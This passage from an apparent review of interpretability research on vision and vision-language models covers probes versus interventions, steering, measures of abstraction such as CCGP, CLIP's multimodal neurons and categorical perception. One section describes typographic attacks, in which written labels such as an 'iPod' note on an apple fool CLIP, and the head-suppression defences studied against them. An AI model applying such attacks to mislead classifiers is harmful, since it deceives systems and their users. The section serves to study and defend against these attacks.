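The assumption may fail. For example, the visual tokens for a banana might raise the rank of "yellow" because "banana" and "yellow" often occur together, even if the encoder has lost the colour. The probe would then wrongly find evidence of the colour in the original image, but noise could remove this cue by making the banana harder to recognise. If so, the noise test would overstate how reliably the probe finds nothing when the colour is missing, and the lower bound would be too high.

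The estimate also treats evidence as unused when the probe succeeds and the VLM answers wrongly, without changing the evidence to test whether the VLM uses it. The researchers give the probe the object's location, an advantage the VLM lacks. Some of the VLM's errors may therefore come from selecting the wrong object, but Veikherman and colleagues count these as failures to use the evidence.

The study's one intervention increased attention from the question to the object's region at every layer, multiplying its weight by about 7.4 before rescaling. This corrected 25.2% of the errors where the probes had found evidence and 12% of those where they had not. The difference supports the study's diagnosis, but the intervention left most of the errors with evidence uncorrected. It also corrected some errors without evidence, which suggests that the probes miss some information or that extra attention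 helps in other ways. The study makes a good case that many errors on simple attributes arise after encoding, but the exact percentages depend on the probe.

### Decodable in every layer, effective in a few

In *Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) compared decoding and intervention in language models trained on images as well as text, using only text questions. In the spatial task, Navigate, the model reads a list of movements and answers whether they lead back to the start. In the control task, it evaluates logical expressions such as "True and not False". The researchers subtracted the average vector for visual tokens from the average for text tokens, and removed the resulting direction while the model answered.

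In Chameleon-7B, which uses one shared vocabulary for text and images, removing the direction at layer 5 (counting from 0) lowered accuracy on Navigate by 27.6 percentage points and raised it on the control task by 5.6. The effect was about 21 points at layers 6 and 7, at most 6 points at each earlier layer, and absent at layer 20. A probe on the full activation distinguished the two tasks with 100% accuracy at all 32 layers, so its accuracy did not indicate at which layers an intervention would work. Much of that accuracy is trivial, because the tasks use different words, such as "left" in Navigate questions and "True" in logical expressions.

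Zhang and colleagues also probed Navigate questions alone to remove the difference in vocabulary. The probe predicted whether the final position was ahead of or behind the start. At layer 5 of Chameleon-7B it was right 84.2% of the time, compared with 67% for always giving the more common answer, so the activations do contain spatial information.

The large drop in accuracy is harder to interpret. Chameleon-7B scored only 42% on Navigate before the intervention, below the roughly 50% expected from guessing yes or no. The fall to about 14% suggests that the intervention partly stopped the model from giving a usable answer, rather than only removing spatial information. The control task shows that the damage was not general, but it does not show what information the direction encodes.

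BAGEL has separate paths for understanding and generating images, both connected to the same language model. In the understanding path, a probe that used only the text-image direction predicted the task with about 73% accuracy at layer 27. But removing that direction from layers 21 to 27 did not selectively harm the spatial tasks. When Zhang and colleagues then removed 16 directions at once, accuracy fell by 19.7 points on the spatial tasks and by 32.3 on the controls, which suggests that the spatial information shares these directions with information the model needs for other tasks.

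Removing the text-image direction in BAGEL's generation path lowered spatial accuracy by 16.8 points more than control accuracy. Removing it at the same strength also lowered the score on a set of school maths problems by 53.6 points, so its role is not purely spatial.

Qwen3-VL-8B shows the opposite mismatch. At layer 8, the text-image direction predicted which task the model was processing with only 54% accuracy, worse than the 82.5% average for random directions. Yet removing it hurt performance on a task about coloured objects far more than removing random directions did. A researcher who chose directions by decoding accuracy would have missed it.

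### Choosing a probe by its effect

Researchers often use the weights of a linear probe as the direction to steer or remove. Emneby and colleagues explain why this can fail even when the probe decodes very well. Their argument concerns probes for continuous properties. An unregularised probe, fitted by ordinary least squares, minimises only the prediction error. A ridge probe also pays a penalty, λ times the sum of its squared weights. If the activations are described by their principal components, which are uncorrelated directions of variation, the weight on each one is

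w = cov / (σ² + λ/n)

where cov is the covariance between that component and the property, σ² is the component's variance, and n is the number of examples. Setting λ to 0 gives the unregularised probe.

Components that hardly vary can get large weights by chance. In a sample of n examples, even a component unrelated to the property has some accidental covariance with it, typically about σσ_f/√n, where σ and σ_f are the standard deviations of the component and the property. Dividing by σ² gives a weight of about σ_f/(σ√n), which grows without limit as σ shrinks.

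For example, a probe might be fitted to 10,000 images to predict a property with a standard deviation of 1. One component has a variance of 1 and a covariance of 0.5 with the property, so its unregularised weight is 0.5. Another has a standard deviation of 0.001 and is unrelated to the property. By chance, its covariance with the property in this sample is about 0.00001, so its weight is 0.00001/0.000001 = 10. The probe's direction therefore points almost entirely along the irrelevant component. The predictions barely suffer, because a weight of 10 on values around 0.001 changes them by only about 0.01. But exchanging activations along this direction hardly changes what the network computes. With a ridge penalty of λ/n = 0.01, the useful weight stays near 0.5 and the irrelevant one falls to about 0.001.

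Emneby and colleagues tested whether Llama-2-7B, a language model, uses the birth years that a probe can decode from its activations. They swapped the part of the activation along the probe's direction between two people born in different decades, then checked whether the predicted decade changed to the other person's. They fitted ridge probes with a range of penalties and kept the one with the smallest error after the swap. For comparison, they used distributed alignment search (DAS), which trains a direction on the results of interventions instead of on decoding.

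| Direction | Decoding error | Error after intervention | Variance along the direction | Angle to DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unregularised probe | 0.067 | 13.7 | 0.021 | 84.7° |
| Ridge probe chosen by intervention | 0.251 | 7.1 | 3.83 | 26.3° |
| DAS | 0.689 | 6.4 | 8.28 | 0° |

The unregularised probe had the lowest decoding error, but its intervention error was the same as with no intervention. The chosen ridge probe nearly halved the intervention error, and its direction was close to that of DAS, although its weights were fitted only for decoding.

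Testing the probes on new data would have exposed the problem in Llama, where the unregularised probe did worse than the ridge probe. The same test would have missed the problem in a small transformer that predicts symbols from a random process. In that model, the unregularised probe decoded new examples about ten times more accurately than the ridge probe, but intervening with it had virtually no effect on the output, so choosing the penalty by decoding accuracy would have selected the wrong probe.

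Emneby and colleagues' mathematics applies to probes for properties such as distance from the camera or the speed of a ball, but not to probes that predict categories. They did not test a vision model. Ridge regression removes one known cause of failure, but it does not guarantee that the network uses the resulting direction.

### Steering physics in VideoMAE

In *Causal Physics Steering in Video World Models via Concept Activation Vectors*, Alam (2026) tried to change how VideoMAE, a masked autoencoder for video, represents physically impossible events. Alam trained a probe at each of the model's 12 layers to classify videos as possible or impossible, using scenes in which objects vanish, jump to another place or pass through each other. Accuracy was highest at layer 5, at 70.1%, but was 69.8% at layer 0. Alam then took the layer-5 probe's weights as a direction v and added αv to every patch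 vector.

Steering with α at 5 raised the probability of "impossible" to 1.0 for the test videos, and steering with α at −5 lowered it to almost 0. Positive steering changed the classification of 25% of videos and negative steering changed 75%, because the probe had already classified about three quarters as impossible. Adding the same direction changed classifications at layers 0 to 5 but not at layers 6 to 11. Alam concludes that physical reasoning in VideoMAE is directly steerable and that the effect is localised in the early and middle layers.

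The difficulty is that the classification comes from the layer-5 probe, not from VideoMAE's own output. If the probe's weights are w, its bias is b and the average patch vector is f, then steering at layer 5 changes its score to

w·(f + αv) + b = w·f + b + α‖w‖

because v is w divided by its length. A large enough α must push the score to either extreme, whether or not VideoMAE uses the direction. Steering at layer 6 or later cannot affect the probe because the network has already computed layer 5. The results for layers 0 to 4 show that the added vector survives as far as layer 5, which is not surprising in a network whose layers add to the vectors they receive.

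The experiment therefore shows that Alam can control a probe, but not that VideoMAE uses the direction to predict video. A better test would be to pass the steered activations to VideoMAE's decoder and check whether the reconstructed pixels change as expected, for example whether a hidden object disappears. Alam proposes connecting the method to pixel generation as a next step.

### Objections to interventions

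An intervention can put a network into a state that no real input would produce. Emneby and colleagues cite a warning by Makelov and colleagues (2024) that such states may activate pathways the network never normally uses. In *Dual-Pathway Circuits of Object Hallucination in Vision-Language Models* (2026), the corrupted run adds noise of three standard deviations to every visual token, creating a state no photograph would produce. An alternative is to copy values from another real image, as Huang and Chang did, which keeps each vector realistic but not always the combination. When they put object A's activation from a two-object image into a one-object image, they created a combination that no single image would produce.

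Zhang and colleagues show how narrow the safe range can be. After removing the text-image direction at layer 5 of Chameleon-7B, they added a fixed amount of it back at layer 6. Adding half a standard deviation raised accuracy on Navigate from 34% to 42%, but adding a full standard deviation reduced it to zero. Random directions also recovered 6.8 points on average, so the improvement is weak evidence about this particular direction. Their evidence from removal is stronger, because none of 20 random directions matched the original direction's selective effect, even when scaled so that removing them changed the activations by the same amount. This rules out the size of the change as the explanation, though it doesn't prove that the altered state is normal.

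Another objection is that one direction may carry only part of a property. In V-JEPA 2, for example, motion can be decoded from dozens of directions, so removing one could easily have no effect on behaviour even if the model uses motion. Researchers can patch whole vectors or remove several directions together, but a failed intervention is still evidence only against the directions they tried. Zhang and colleagues first found no effect in Chameleon-30B across 19 combinations of layers and intervention strengths, using a direction they had estimated without passing real images through the model. When they recalculated the direction from real images, removing it from a block of middle layers lowered accuracy on Navigate by 33.6 points and barely affected the control task.

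Patching can show that an activation influences the output without showing what the activation encodes. Huang and Chang acknowledge that it could be a count or some intermediate signal. Choosing the inputs carefully can narrow the possibilities. *Encoded but Disconnected* (2026) patches activations from an image that a VLM gets right into a run on an image that it gets wrong. The two images always have different correct answers, and the patch succeeds only if the output becomes the correct answer for the second image. This excludes cases where the patch carries over the first image's answer.

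A stricter test is to predict the size of the change as well as its direction. If the rectangle's middle-layer activation in the counting ViT encoded "four objects", moving it into a one-object image should make the model answer 4. The model answered 2, so the activation probably does not encode that number, though it could still encode that other objects are present.

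## Abstraction as stability across changes in appearance

A representation of a property is abstract, across a given set of conditions, when a readout (usually a linear probe) learned under some of those conditions works under the others. The conditions can be photographs and sketches, front and rear views, or anything else that changes an image's appearance but not the property. A network could encode "animal" one way for photographs and a completely different way for sketches. A probe trained on both kinds of picture would still decode the property, and later layers might use both codes, but the representation would not be abstract.

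### Transformational abstraction

John Locke wrote in 1690 that the general idea of a triangle can be neither equilateral nor scalene, "but all and none of these at once", and George Berkeley ridiculed him for it. Buckner, in *Empiricism without Magic*, treats Locke's remark as a real question about how a general idea can cover examples whose features contradict each other.

One account of abstraction is that the mind leaves out whatever differs between triangles, but to do that it must already be able to detect what they share. George Berkeley and David Hume argued that one particular triangle can stand in for the rest, which doesn't explain how the mind picks a suitable triangle and ignores its irrelevant details. In mathematics, an abstract property is often one that stays the same under every transformation, as the number of objects in a set stays the same whatever order they are counted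 in. That definition is too strict for everyday categories, because no feature is exactly the same in all chairs.

Buckner's own answer, transformational abstraction, doesn't require perfect invariance. A network converts its representation of each example, step by step, into formats that tolerate more "nuisance variation", such as changes of size, position and rotation. Its representations of all cats need not be identical, as long as front and rear views of a cat are closer together than front views of a cat and a dog. In a convolutional network, filters that detect a feature in one place alternate with units that combine the results from neighbouring places, so tolerance to small shifts builds up over the layers.

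Buckner borrows a picture of this process from neuroscience, in which each category's activations lie on a sheet of paper and the sheets start out crumpled together in a ball. The layers unfold the sheets until a flat boundary can separate the categories. The general idea of a triangle is then a region of activation space that includes equilateral and scalene triangles without being an image of either. Abstraction of this kind does not require losing detail. If each triangle keeps its own place within the region, a system could run the transformations backwards and recover the particular triangle it started from.

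A flat boundary fitted to images of cats and dogs from every angle is not quite enough to show stability across viewpoints, because a boundary learned only from front views might still fail on rear views.

### Training on photographs and testing on sketches

Bernardi, Benna and colleagues (2020) introduced cross-condition generalisation performance (CCGP) in *The geometry of abstraction in hippocampus and prefrontal cortex*. CCGP is the accuracy of a linear decoder in conditions that were absent from its training. An ordinary probe test also uses new images, but from the same conditions as the training images.

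A hypothetical layer with three entries per activation shows how much the two scores can differ. The table gives the average activation for four kinds of picture in two possible layouts.

| Picture | Crossed layout | Parallelogram layout |
|---|---|---|
| Photo of an animal | (0, 0, 0) | (0, 0, 0) |
| Photo of a vehicle | (1, 0, 0.1) | (1, 0, 0.1) |
| Sketch of an animal | (1, 1, 0) | (0, 1, 0) |
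| Sketch of a vehicle | (0, 1, 0.1) | (1, 1, 0.1) |

In the crossed layout, a probe trained on all four kinds of picture scores 100%. The third entry is 0 for animals and 0.1 for vehicles, so a threshold of 0.05 separates them. A probe trained only on photographs relies mainly on the first entry, where the difference is ten times larger. If its boundary lies halfway between the two kinds of photograph, its score for an activation (x, y, z) is

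s = x + 0.1z − 0.505

and it predicts "vehicle" when s is positive. A sketched animal gets 1 − 0.505 = 0.495, and a sketched vehicle gets 0.01 − 0.505 = −0.495. Both predictions are wrong, so the probe scores 0% on sketches. In the parallelogram layout the same probe gives sketched animals −0.505 and sketched vehicles 0.505, and it scores 100%.

A score of 0% means that the main code for animals and vehicles has reversed, not that the sketches lack the information. A score of 50% would mean that the photo-trained probe is no better than guessing. *Neural geometry in the human hippocampus enables generalization across spatial position* gives a milder example from brain recordings. A decoder trained to distinguish left from right for a person's own position on a screen scored 73% for the position of the prey the person had chosen and 32% for the prey they had not chosen. The paper interprets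 the 32% score as an inverted code.

A little noise would also lower the perfect score of the probe trained on everything. If each entry varied randomly with a standard deviation of 0.1, a threshold on the third entry would be right only about 69% of the time.

Alleman, Lindsey and Fusi (2024), in *Task Structure and Nonlinearity Jointly Determine Learned Representational Geometry*, describe the procedure for k properties with two values each. They fix the other k − 1 properties at one combination of values, train a decoder for the remaining property, and test it on the 2^(k−1) − 1 other combinations. They repeat this, training on each combination in turn, and average the results. In the example, this means training on photographs and testing on sketches, then the reverse. The crossed layout scores 0% both ways. Bernardi and colleagues count a property as abstract only if its CCGP differs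 significantly from the score of a layout with randomly placed conditions.

Their other measure, the parallelism score, compares directions and needs no decoder. For each condition c, such as photographs, the researcher computes

v_c = (average activation for vehicles in c) − (average activation for animals in c)

The score is the average cosine similarity between these vectors over all pairs of conditions. In the crossed layout, the vectors are (1, 0, 0.1) for photographs and (−1, 0, 0.1) for sketches, which gives −0.98. In the parallelogram layout they are identical, which gives 1.

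A high parallelism score does not guarantee that a probe will transfer. If 2 were added to the first entry of every sketch's vector in the parallelogram layout, the parallelism score would still be 1, but the photo-trained probe would label every sketch a vehicle and score 50%. Photos and sketches would still share a direction, but they would need different thresholds, a problem that only CCGP can detect.

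### Generalising without discarding detail

The second entry of the parallelogram layout still distinguishes photographs from sketches, and a style probe trained on animals works on vehicles. A layer could make a category probe transfer between photographs and sketches more crudely, by putting all animals at one point and all vehicles at another. Bernardi and colleagues point out that such clustering makes one property abstract but loses information about every other property.

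When abstraction is defined by distance, a change of appearance should move an activation less than a change of content. Clustering also fits this definition, but the parallelogram does not, because redrawing a photographed animal as a sketch moves the activation by 1, about the same as the distance of 1.005 between a photographed animal and a photographed vehicle. Distance describes the whole activation, while CCGP tests one property at a time, so a layer can represent animals and vehicles abstractly even though its activations change a great deal with style.

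The parallelogram limits which distinctions a linear probe can learn. There are three ways to divide the four kinds of picture into equal pairs: by content, by style, and by grouping photographed animals with sketched vehicles. A linear probe can learn all three from the crossed layout, but only content and style from the parallelogram. Bernardi and colleagues call the average accuracy over all such divisions the shattering dimensionality. It usually falls as CCGP rises, but moving the corners of a square far enough out of their plane makes every division decodable while CCGP stays high.

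They found this compromise in monkeys. The animals held or released a button in response to each of four images. The correct responses and rewards changed every 50 to 70 trials, and nothing on the screen showed which set of rules applied. After seeing the change for one image, the monkeys adjusted to the others better than chance, so they apparently tracked the rules as a whole. Neurons in the hippocampus and two areas of the prefrontal cortex encoded several variables with high CCGP, including the hidden set of rules. Many other divisions of the eight combinations of image and rule set could also be decoded.

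Networks trained on the same task can develop different geometry. Alleman and colleagues trained small networks to sort four random clusters of inputs into two classes, varying only the activation function, the nonlinear step that each unit applies to its input. Some networks used tanh, which is smooth and symmetric, and others used ReLU, which sets negative values to zero. The class was easy to decode from both, but the tanh networks had higher parallelism and CCGP, while the ReLU networks kept more of the original arrangement of the inputs. A probe trained on all the conditions would not have revealed this difference in abstraction.

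*Compositional generalization through abstract representations in human and artificial neural networks* (Ito, Klinger and colleagues, 2022) connected parallelism to behaviour. Small networks learned rules about logic, perception and movement, which combined into 64 tasks. During pretraining on simpler exercises, parallelism and accuracy on the untrained tasks rose together. This would be expected if parallel codes help a network recombine rules, but training could also improve both without one causing the other. In brain scans of people doing the same tasks, average parallelism in the regions with significant scores was only 0.15 to 0.29, so even useful codes can be far from a perfect parallelogram.

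For vision models, the closest result so far is from V-JEPA 2. A probe for direction of motion, trained on one half of the frame, began to work on the other half about a third of the way through the network. This shows abstraction across position, but not across style or viewpoint.

### The multimodal neurons in CLIP

The best-known case of abstraction across very different kinds of image comes from CLIP and follows an earlier finding in the human brain. In *Multimodal neural networks better explain multivoxel patterns in the hippocampus*, Choksi, VanRullen and colleagues (2022) recount the discovery of a neuron in the human hippocampus that responded to the actress Halle Berry. It fired for different photographs of her, including some in her Catwoman costume, and for the letters of her name.

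Goh, Olah and colleagues (2021), in *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, found similar units in CLIP. They studied a convolutional version of the image encoder. They adjusted an image's pixels to maximize a neuron's activation, and they also collected the dataset images that activated the neuron most strongly. Michael Petrov and Gabriel Goh found the first striking case, a "Spider-Man" neuron, among these dataset images. According to OpenAI's *Multimodal neurons*, it responds to a spider, to an image of the word "spider", and to the comic-book character in costume or in a drawing. Other neurons respond to famous people, emotions, regions of the world and art styles.

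A neuron like this resembles a very simple readout that transfers. If a researcher used photographs of spiders to choose a threshold on its activation, the same threshold might pick out drawings of spiders and their written names. But the neuron's strongest responses cannot show how often it fails to respond when a spider is present, or how often it responds weakly to something unrelated. Measuring CCGP would require a full set of photographs, drawings and words, including those for which the neuron's response is wrong.

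Examining neurons one at a time can miss properties that a model represents abstractly. CLIP can often recognise that a photograph shows San Francisco, but OpenAI could not find a San Francisco neuron. The researchers suspect that CLIP encodes the city as a direction across many neurons, or in some more complicated way.

*Multimodal Neurons in Pretrained Text-Only Transformers* (2023) provides evidence that some multimodal neurons affect what a model produces. It located neurons in a language model originally trained only on text that respond to particular image content. Changing their activations could remove the corresponding concepts from the model's captions.

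### What written labels reveal

Alec Radford, who developed CLIP, first noticed that the model was learning to read. After the team found that CLIP was using text to classify images, he proposed trying to fool it with written words. One of its neurons responds both to piggy banks and to the string "$$$", and adding dollar signs to a photograph of a poodle made CLIP classify the dog as a piggy bank. Handwritten notes on real objects can also fool the model. The Decoder's *OpenAI discovers AI neuron previously known only from humans* describes how CLIP classified an apple with a handwritten "iPod" note on it as an iPod.

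OpenAI called these typographic attacks and discussed them under the heading "Fallacies of abstraction". The weakness also appears in later models. *Not What You Asked For* (2026) cites a test of 99 vision-language models in which misleading text lowered accuracy by 26% on average.

The attacks show that CLIP's abstraction covers some changes of appearance and not others. Replacing a photograph of an apple with a drawing can leave the representation largely intact, but sticking a note on the apple changes it. The attacks don't show that CLIP never had an abstract representation of apples and was only matching words. A fair test of abstraction for "apple" would train a probe on plain apples and test it on apples with written labels stuck on them. CLIP's own classifications suggest that the probe would often fail.

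The attacks also follow from the abstraction that made the neurons famous. A neuron that responds equally to a spider and to the word "spider" does not distinguish an object from its name. This can help match images to captions, because a photograph with "iPod" written on it may well have a caption that mentions an iPod, but it harms a classifier that is supposed to name the object. In terms of the layouts above, the problem is clustering. If the representation had a separate dimension for whether something is written or depicted, and the classifier used it, the model could recognise both the object and the word without confusing them.

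Vision-transformer versions of CLIP process written text at least partly separately from other visual content. *Dyslexify* (2025) identified attention heads (the parallel units that carry out attention) in the second half of the layers that transfer information about written text to the CLS token. Disabling them raised accuracy by up to 22.06% on a version of ImageNet-100 with misleading text, and lowered it by less than 1% on the ordinary version. *Label-Free Localization and Test-Time Suppression of CLIP's Typographic Circuits* (2026) instead shifted attention in the selected heads away from the image patches. This improved performance by up to 46.9% across five CLIP models and four tests, and reduced general accuracy by at most 1%. *Towards Robustness against Typographic Attack with Training-free Concept Localization* (2026) found that similar interventions also help larger VLMs answer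 questions about images with misleading text.

These results suggest that the shared representation of a thing and its written name is partly the product of two converging pathways, one for reading and one for recognising objects. The intervention studies used transformers, but Goh and colleagues studied a convolutional network, so the Spider-Man neuron may work differently.

### More layers or broader data

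CLIP learned from 400 million varied images with captions, so its abstraction could come from its layers or from its data. Orientale Caputo, Seiffert and colleagues (2024) argue in *Absolute abstraction* that additional layers are not enough and that the training data must also be broad. If a network with limited capacity has to describe animals from many planets instead of only Earth, it needs new features for the large differences between planets and has to drop some fine distinctions, such as the one between whales and dolphins.

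They turn this into a mathematical procedure. A code describes each input with n features that are either on or off, ordered from the broadest to the most detailed. One step of the procedure adds a new broad feature that is on for half of the inputs, moves the others down one place, and drops the most detailed. It also makes the state with every feature off more common, so that the average number of bits needed to describe an input stays the same. Repeating the step always leads to the same family of distributions, whatever the starting point. The researchers call it the Hierarchical Feature Model:

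h(s) = e^(−g·m(s)) / Z

Here s is a pattern of features, m(s) is the position of the most detailed feature that is on, g controls how quickly detailed patterns become rare, and Z makes the probabilities add up to 1. By this measure, a layer is more abstract the closer its distribution of patterns is to this model.

The experiments used deep belief networks, an older type of generative network, and autoencoders, which compress an image and rebuild it. The narrowest training set contained only handwritten 2s. Broader ones added the other digits, letters and pictures of clothing, and some belief networks also trained on small colour photographs. In the autoencoders, the compressed code moved closer to the model both as the data became broader and as the number of layers increased. The code in the belief networks also generally moved closer, but at a fixed layer it first approached the model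 and then moved away as the data became broader. Limited capacity may explain the reversal, since one network's representation collapsed when it also had to learn the colour photographs.

This is evidence that breadth affects the statistics of a code independently of the number of layers. It is much weaker evidence about abstraction in the sense of transfer, because the measure, by design, doesn't depend on what the patterns stand for. If someone randomly exchanged the patterns between images, so that a handwritten 2 received the pattern of a shoe, the distribution of patterns, and therefore the distance from the model, would stay the same, but a probe for shoes trained on some images would no longer work on others. A researcher could test the claim about breadth directly by training the same network on narrower and broader data and comparing CCGP across changes that neither training set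 contained.

### Rebuilding an image from its features

Whether an encoder has discarded detail is a separate question, and reconstruction tests this more directly than a probe for a single property. In *Image Reconstruction as a Tool for Feature Analysis*, Allakhverdov, Tarasov and colleagues (2025) froze an image encoder and trained a second network, called a reconstructor, to turn the encoder's final patch vectors back into pixels. The reconstructor learned from 115,000 photographs by minimising the squared difference between the original and rebuilt pixels. If it can reliably rebuild a detail, the patch vectors must contain information about that detail.

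The main comparison was between SigLIP and SigLIP2, which have the same architecture. SigLIP, a relative of CLIP, learns only to match images with text. SigLIP2 also learns to write captions, match its own outputs across views of an image and predict hidden patches. SigLIP2 gave better reconstructions at all four image sizes tested, which fits the idea that matching captions lets an encoder discard image details that captions leave out. However, SigLIP was trained only on English data, while SigLIP2's data was multilingual, so the training objectives may not explain the whole difference.

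The researchers scored each reconstruction by encoding it and the original with CLIP or SigLIP2 and measuring the cosine similarity of the resulting vectors. If the encoder is insensitive to some detail, the reconstruction can omit that detail without lowering its score.

Another difficulty is that a reconstructor can guess. It has seen many lawns and can paint one green even if the patch vectors contain only "grass". Allakhverdov and colleagues provide a useful check on this, because they also rebuilt images whose red and blue channels they had swapped. The unnatural colours came back, so the encoder must have retained information about colour itself. They then learned a single matrix Q that turns the patch vectors of an ordinary image into those of its colour-swapped version:

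f′ = Qf, where QᵀQ = I and QQ = I

The first condition preserves lengths and angles, and the second means that applying Q twice restores the original, just as swapping the channels twice does. The researchers learned Q from 1,024 images and applied it to new ones. The reconstructions closely matched those of images whose channels had been swapped at the pixel level. One linear operation therefore changes colour in much the same way across many scenes. This stability is similar to parallelism, although Q is a reflection and not a constant shift.

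A good reconstruction doesn't show how abstract a representation is, since raw pixels allow perfect reconstruction and a layer with a parallelogram layout could too. A poor reconstruction is harder to interpret, because the encoder may have discarded the detail or the reconstructor may have failed to extract it. Badger's dalmatian images, which were adjusted to match a late ResNet-50 activation, avoid part of this difficulty by showing directly that different patterns of spots can give almost the same activation.

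### Two accounts of abstraction in VLMs

Two studies from 2026 seem to conflict on where abstraction occurs in the language model of a VLM. Palacios and colleagues place it in the early-middle layers, while Deng, Ju and colleagues, in *Causal Probing for Internal Visual Representations in Multimodal Large Language Models*, place abstract concepts near the end.

Palacios and colleagues used label overlap, the share of an activation's nearest neighbours that come from images of the same class. It peaked at 0.9 about 40% of the way through LLaVA's layers, and about halfway through the two other models they highlight. They also tested whether the models need these layers. In one intervention, they left the visual tokens unchanged through a range of layers and stopped the text tokens from attending to them. The models kept more than 90% of their performance when this was done in the first six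 layers, and lost the most when it was done in layers around 8 in LLaVA, 12 in InternVL2 and 16 in OneVision. When the researchers repeated LLaVA's visual training but adjusted only layers 6 to 16 of its language model, it reached 98.9% of its usual performance. It reached 93.7% when they trained the other 21 layers instead.

Deng and colleagues used steering. For each concept, they took 100 pairs of images, with the concept present in only one image of each pair, and averaged the differences between the paired activations at the last token. They added this average to the model's activations at one layer while the model processed another image, then checked whether the output mentioned the concept. The evenness score in the table is near 0 when successes are concentrated in a few layers and 1 when every layer works equally well. The first two columns of numbers are averages over six models.

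| Type of concept | Success rate at the best layer | Evenness across layers | Most effective layers in Gemma 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Objects, such as a cat | 59% | 0.07 | middle and final |
| Visual styles, such as cartoon | 26% | 0.34 | spread throughout |
| Emotions, such as happiness | 75% | 0.34 | middle |
| Abstract concepts, such as justice | 25% | 0.43 | late |

The studies disagree mostly because they use the word "abstract" differently. For Deng and colleagues, an abstract concept is one without a direct visible counterpart, such as justice or danger. Palacios and colleagues studied classes of images, and for them abstraction means grouping different examples of a class together. These classes are closer to the objects in the steering study, where one of the two peaks is also in the middle layers, so the studies are compatible on the concepts they share.

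Label overlap and steering also test different things. Label overlap measures an arrangement the model produced by itself, while steering tests where an added vector most easily changes the model's output. The model predicts its next word from the last token, so a vector taken from a late layer there could represent the word "justice" more than anything the model has recognised in the image. This can't be the whole explanation, because emotions also have names but were easiest to steer in the middle layers.

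The evidence for late abstract concepts has other limits. Even at the best layer, steering failed about three quarters of the time. Deng and colleagues show the late pattern in two sizes of Gemma 3 and report that patterns vary considerably between model families. They also conclude that the network spreads abstract concepts across its layers, but this depends on the measure. By success rate, abstract concepts have an evenness of 0.43, against 0.07 for objects. The gap is much smaller when measured by how similar the output is in meaning to the concept (0.04 against 0.02) or by the change in the word's internal score (0.94 against 0.93).

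Label overlap has a different weakness, since it can be close to 1 even when a probe trained on photographs scores 0% on sketches. This happens in the crossed layout from the earlier example if each of the four kinds of picture forms a tight group with many images, because almost every nearest neighbour of a photographed animal is then another photographed animal. Palacios and colleagues partly address this by replacing images with captions of the same content. In the middle layers, images that were close neighbours tended to have captions that were close neighbours too. But they computed the neighbours separately for images and captions, so a probe trained on images could still fail on captions. The two sets can have the same internal arrangement while one is rotated relative to the other.

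So neither study measures transfer. A direct comparison would test both "dog" and "danger" in one VLM. At every layer, researchers would train a probe for each concept on photographs, test it on drawings and captions, and then steer the model along that probe's direction. If the "danger" probe transferred well in the middle layers but steered the model only in late ones, the late peak would reflect how the model turns the concept into words. If transfer also appeared late, the model would probably form "danger" later than "dog".

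## Categories, their boundaries and their hierarchy

An abstract representation does not have to be categorical. Researchers who call a representation categorical may mean that it allows sorting, or that it shows clustering or stretching. Sorting means that a classifier can separate the activations into kinds. Clustering means that activations of the same kind lie closer together than activations of different kinds. Stretching means that a small change to the image moves the activation further when the change crosses the boundary between two kinds than when it stays inside one.

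Sorting depends on the classifier as much as on the activations, so only clustering and stretching describe the format of the representation. Two made-up codes for a series of six images, which turns a cat into a dog in equal steps, show the difference:

| Image | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even code | 0 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.8 | 1 |
| Stretched code | 0 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.95 | 1 |

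A threshold of 0.5 sorts the images perfectly in both codes. In the even code every step is 0.2, so the only boundary is the one the classifier adds. In the stretched code the step from image 3 to image 4 is 0.8, sixteen times as large as each of the others.

Clusters can also come from the choice of images. If a researcher tests the even code only on images 1, 2, 5 and 6, the activations form two separate groups because the test includes no images halfway between a cat and a dog. Most collections of photographs have the same gap, so a test for stretching needs intermediate images.

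### Categorical perception

Categorical perception means telling two stimuli apart more easily when they fall on opposite sides of a category boundary than when they belong to the same category. In 1957 Liberman and colleagues found that American English speakers could tell a "ba" from a "da" more easily than one "ba" from another, even when both pairs differed by the same physical amount. Later experiments found similar effects for colours and for faces morphed from Kennedy to Clinton, and also in other animals.

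Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal (2021), in *Categorical Perception*, argue that learning to classify should produce this effect in any system with noisy units. Far from the boundary, a small error about the stimulus rarely changes the correct category, but near the boundary it often does. For a code with many units, they derive the cost

cost = ½ ∫ [F_cat(x) / F_code(x)] p(x) dx

x is a position along the series, and p(x) is how common that position is. F_cat(x) measures how sharply the category probabilities change at x, and F_code(x) measures how sharply the activations change there.

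Suppose half of the images lie near the boundary, where F_cat is 9, and the other half lie elsewhere, where F_cat is 1. The network has a total sensitivity of 4 to divide between the two regions. An even split of 2 and 2 gives a loss of ½ × (9/2 + 1/2)/2 = 1.25. Giving 3 to the boundary and 1 to the rest reduces the loss to 1. An efficient code therefore stretches distances where the category is uncertain.

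To test this, Bonnasse-Gahot and Nadal used morphs, series of images that change smoothly from one class to another. Blending the pixels of a handwritten 4 and a 9 would only superimpose them, so they trained an autoencoder to compress and rebuild digits, moved in small steps between the codes for the two digits, and rebuilt an image at each step. They then ran the series through a classifier and measured the cosine distance between the activations of neighbouring images. This distance was roughly the same along the whole series before the classifier was trained, but had a clear peak at the class boundary afterwards.

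For a network with three hidden layers, they lined up many such series at the point where the network gave both digits equal probability, then averaged them. Every layer had a peak, which grew from layer to layer.

One experiment with photographs used a convolutional network trained on 25,000 pictures of cats and dogs. A separate image generator produced a loop of 28 pictures that changed from one dog to a cat, then to a different cat, a different dog and back to the first dog. The steps between the two cats and between the two dogs served as controls. In the first convolutional layers, the largest distance between neighbouring pictures came from a tongue appearing in an open mouth, not from the category boundary. Late convolutional layers still separated pictures within a category, but the distance also peaked between cats and dogs. In the last hidden layer, neighbouring pictures were easy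 to tell apart only if they were on opposite sides of the boundary.

Their categoricality index instead measures clustering, by comparing the distances between images of the same class with the distances between images of different classes. The index is 0 if the two sets of distances have the same distribution and 1 if they do not overlap. In an untrained copy of VGG16, a convolutional network, the index was flat across layers. In the network trained on ImageNet, it was about the same as in the untrained copy for the first layers, then rose and was highest in the last two hidden layers.

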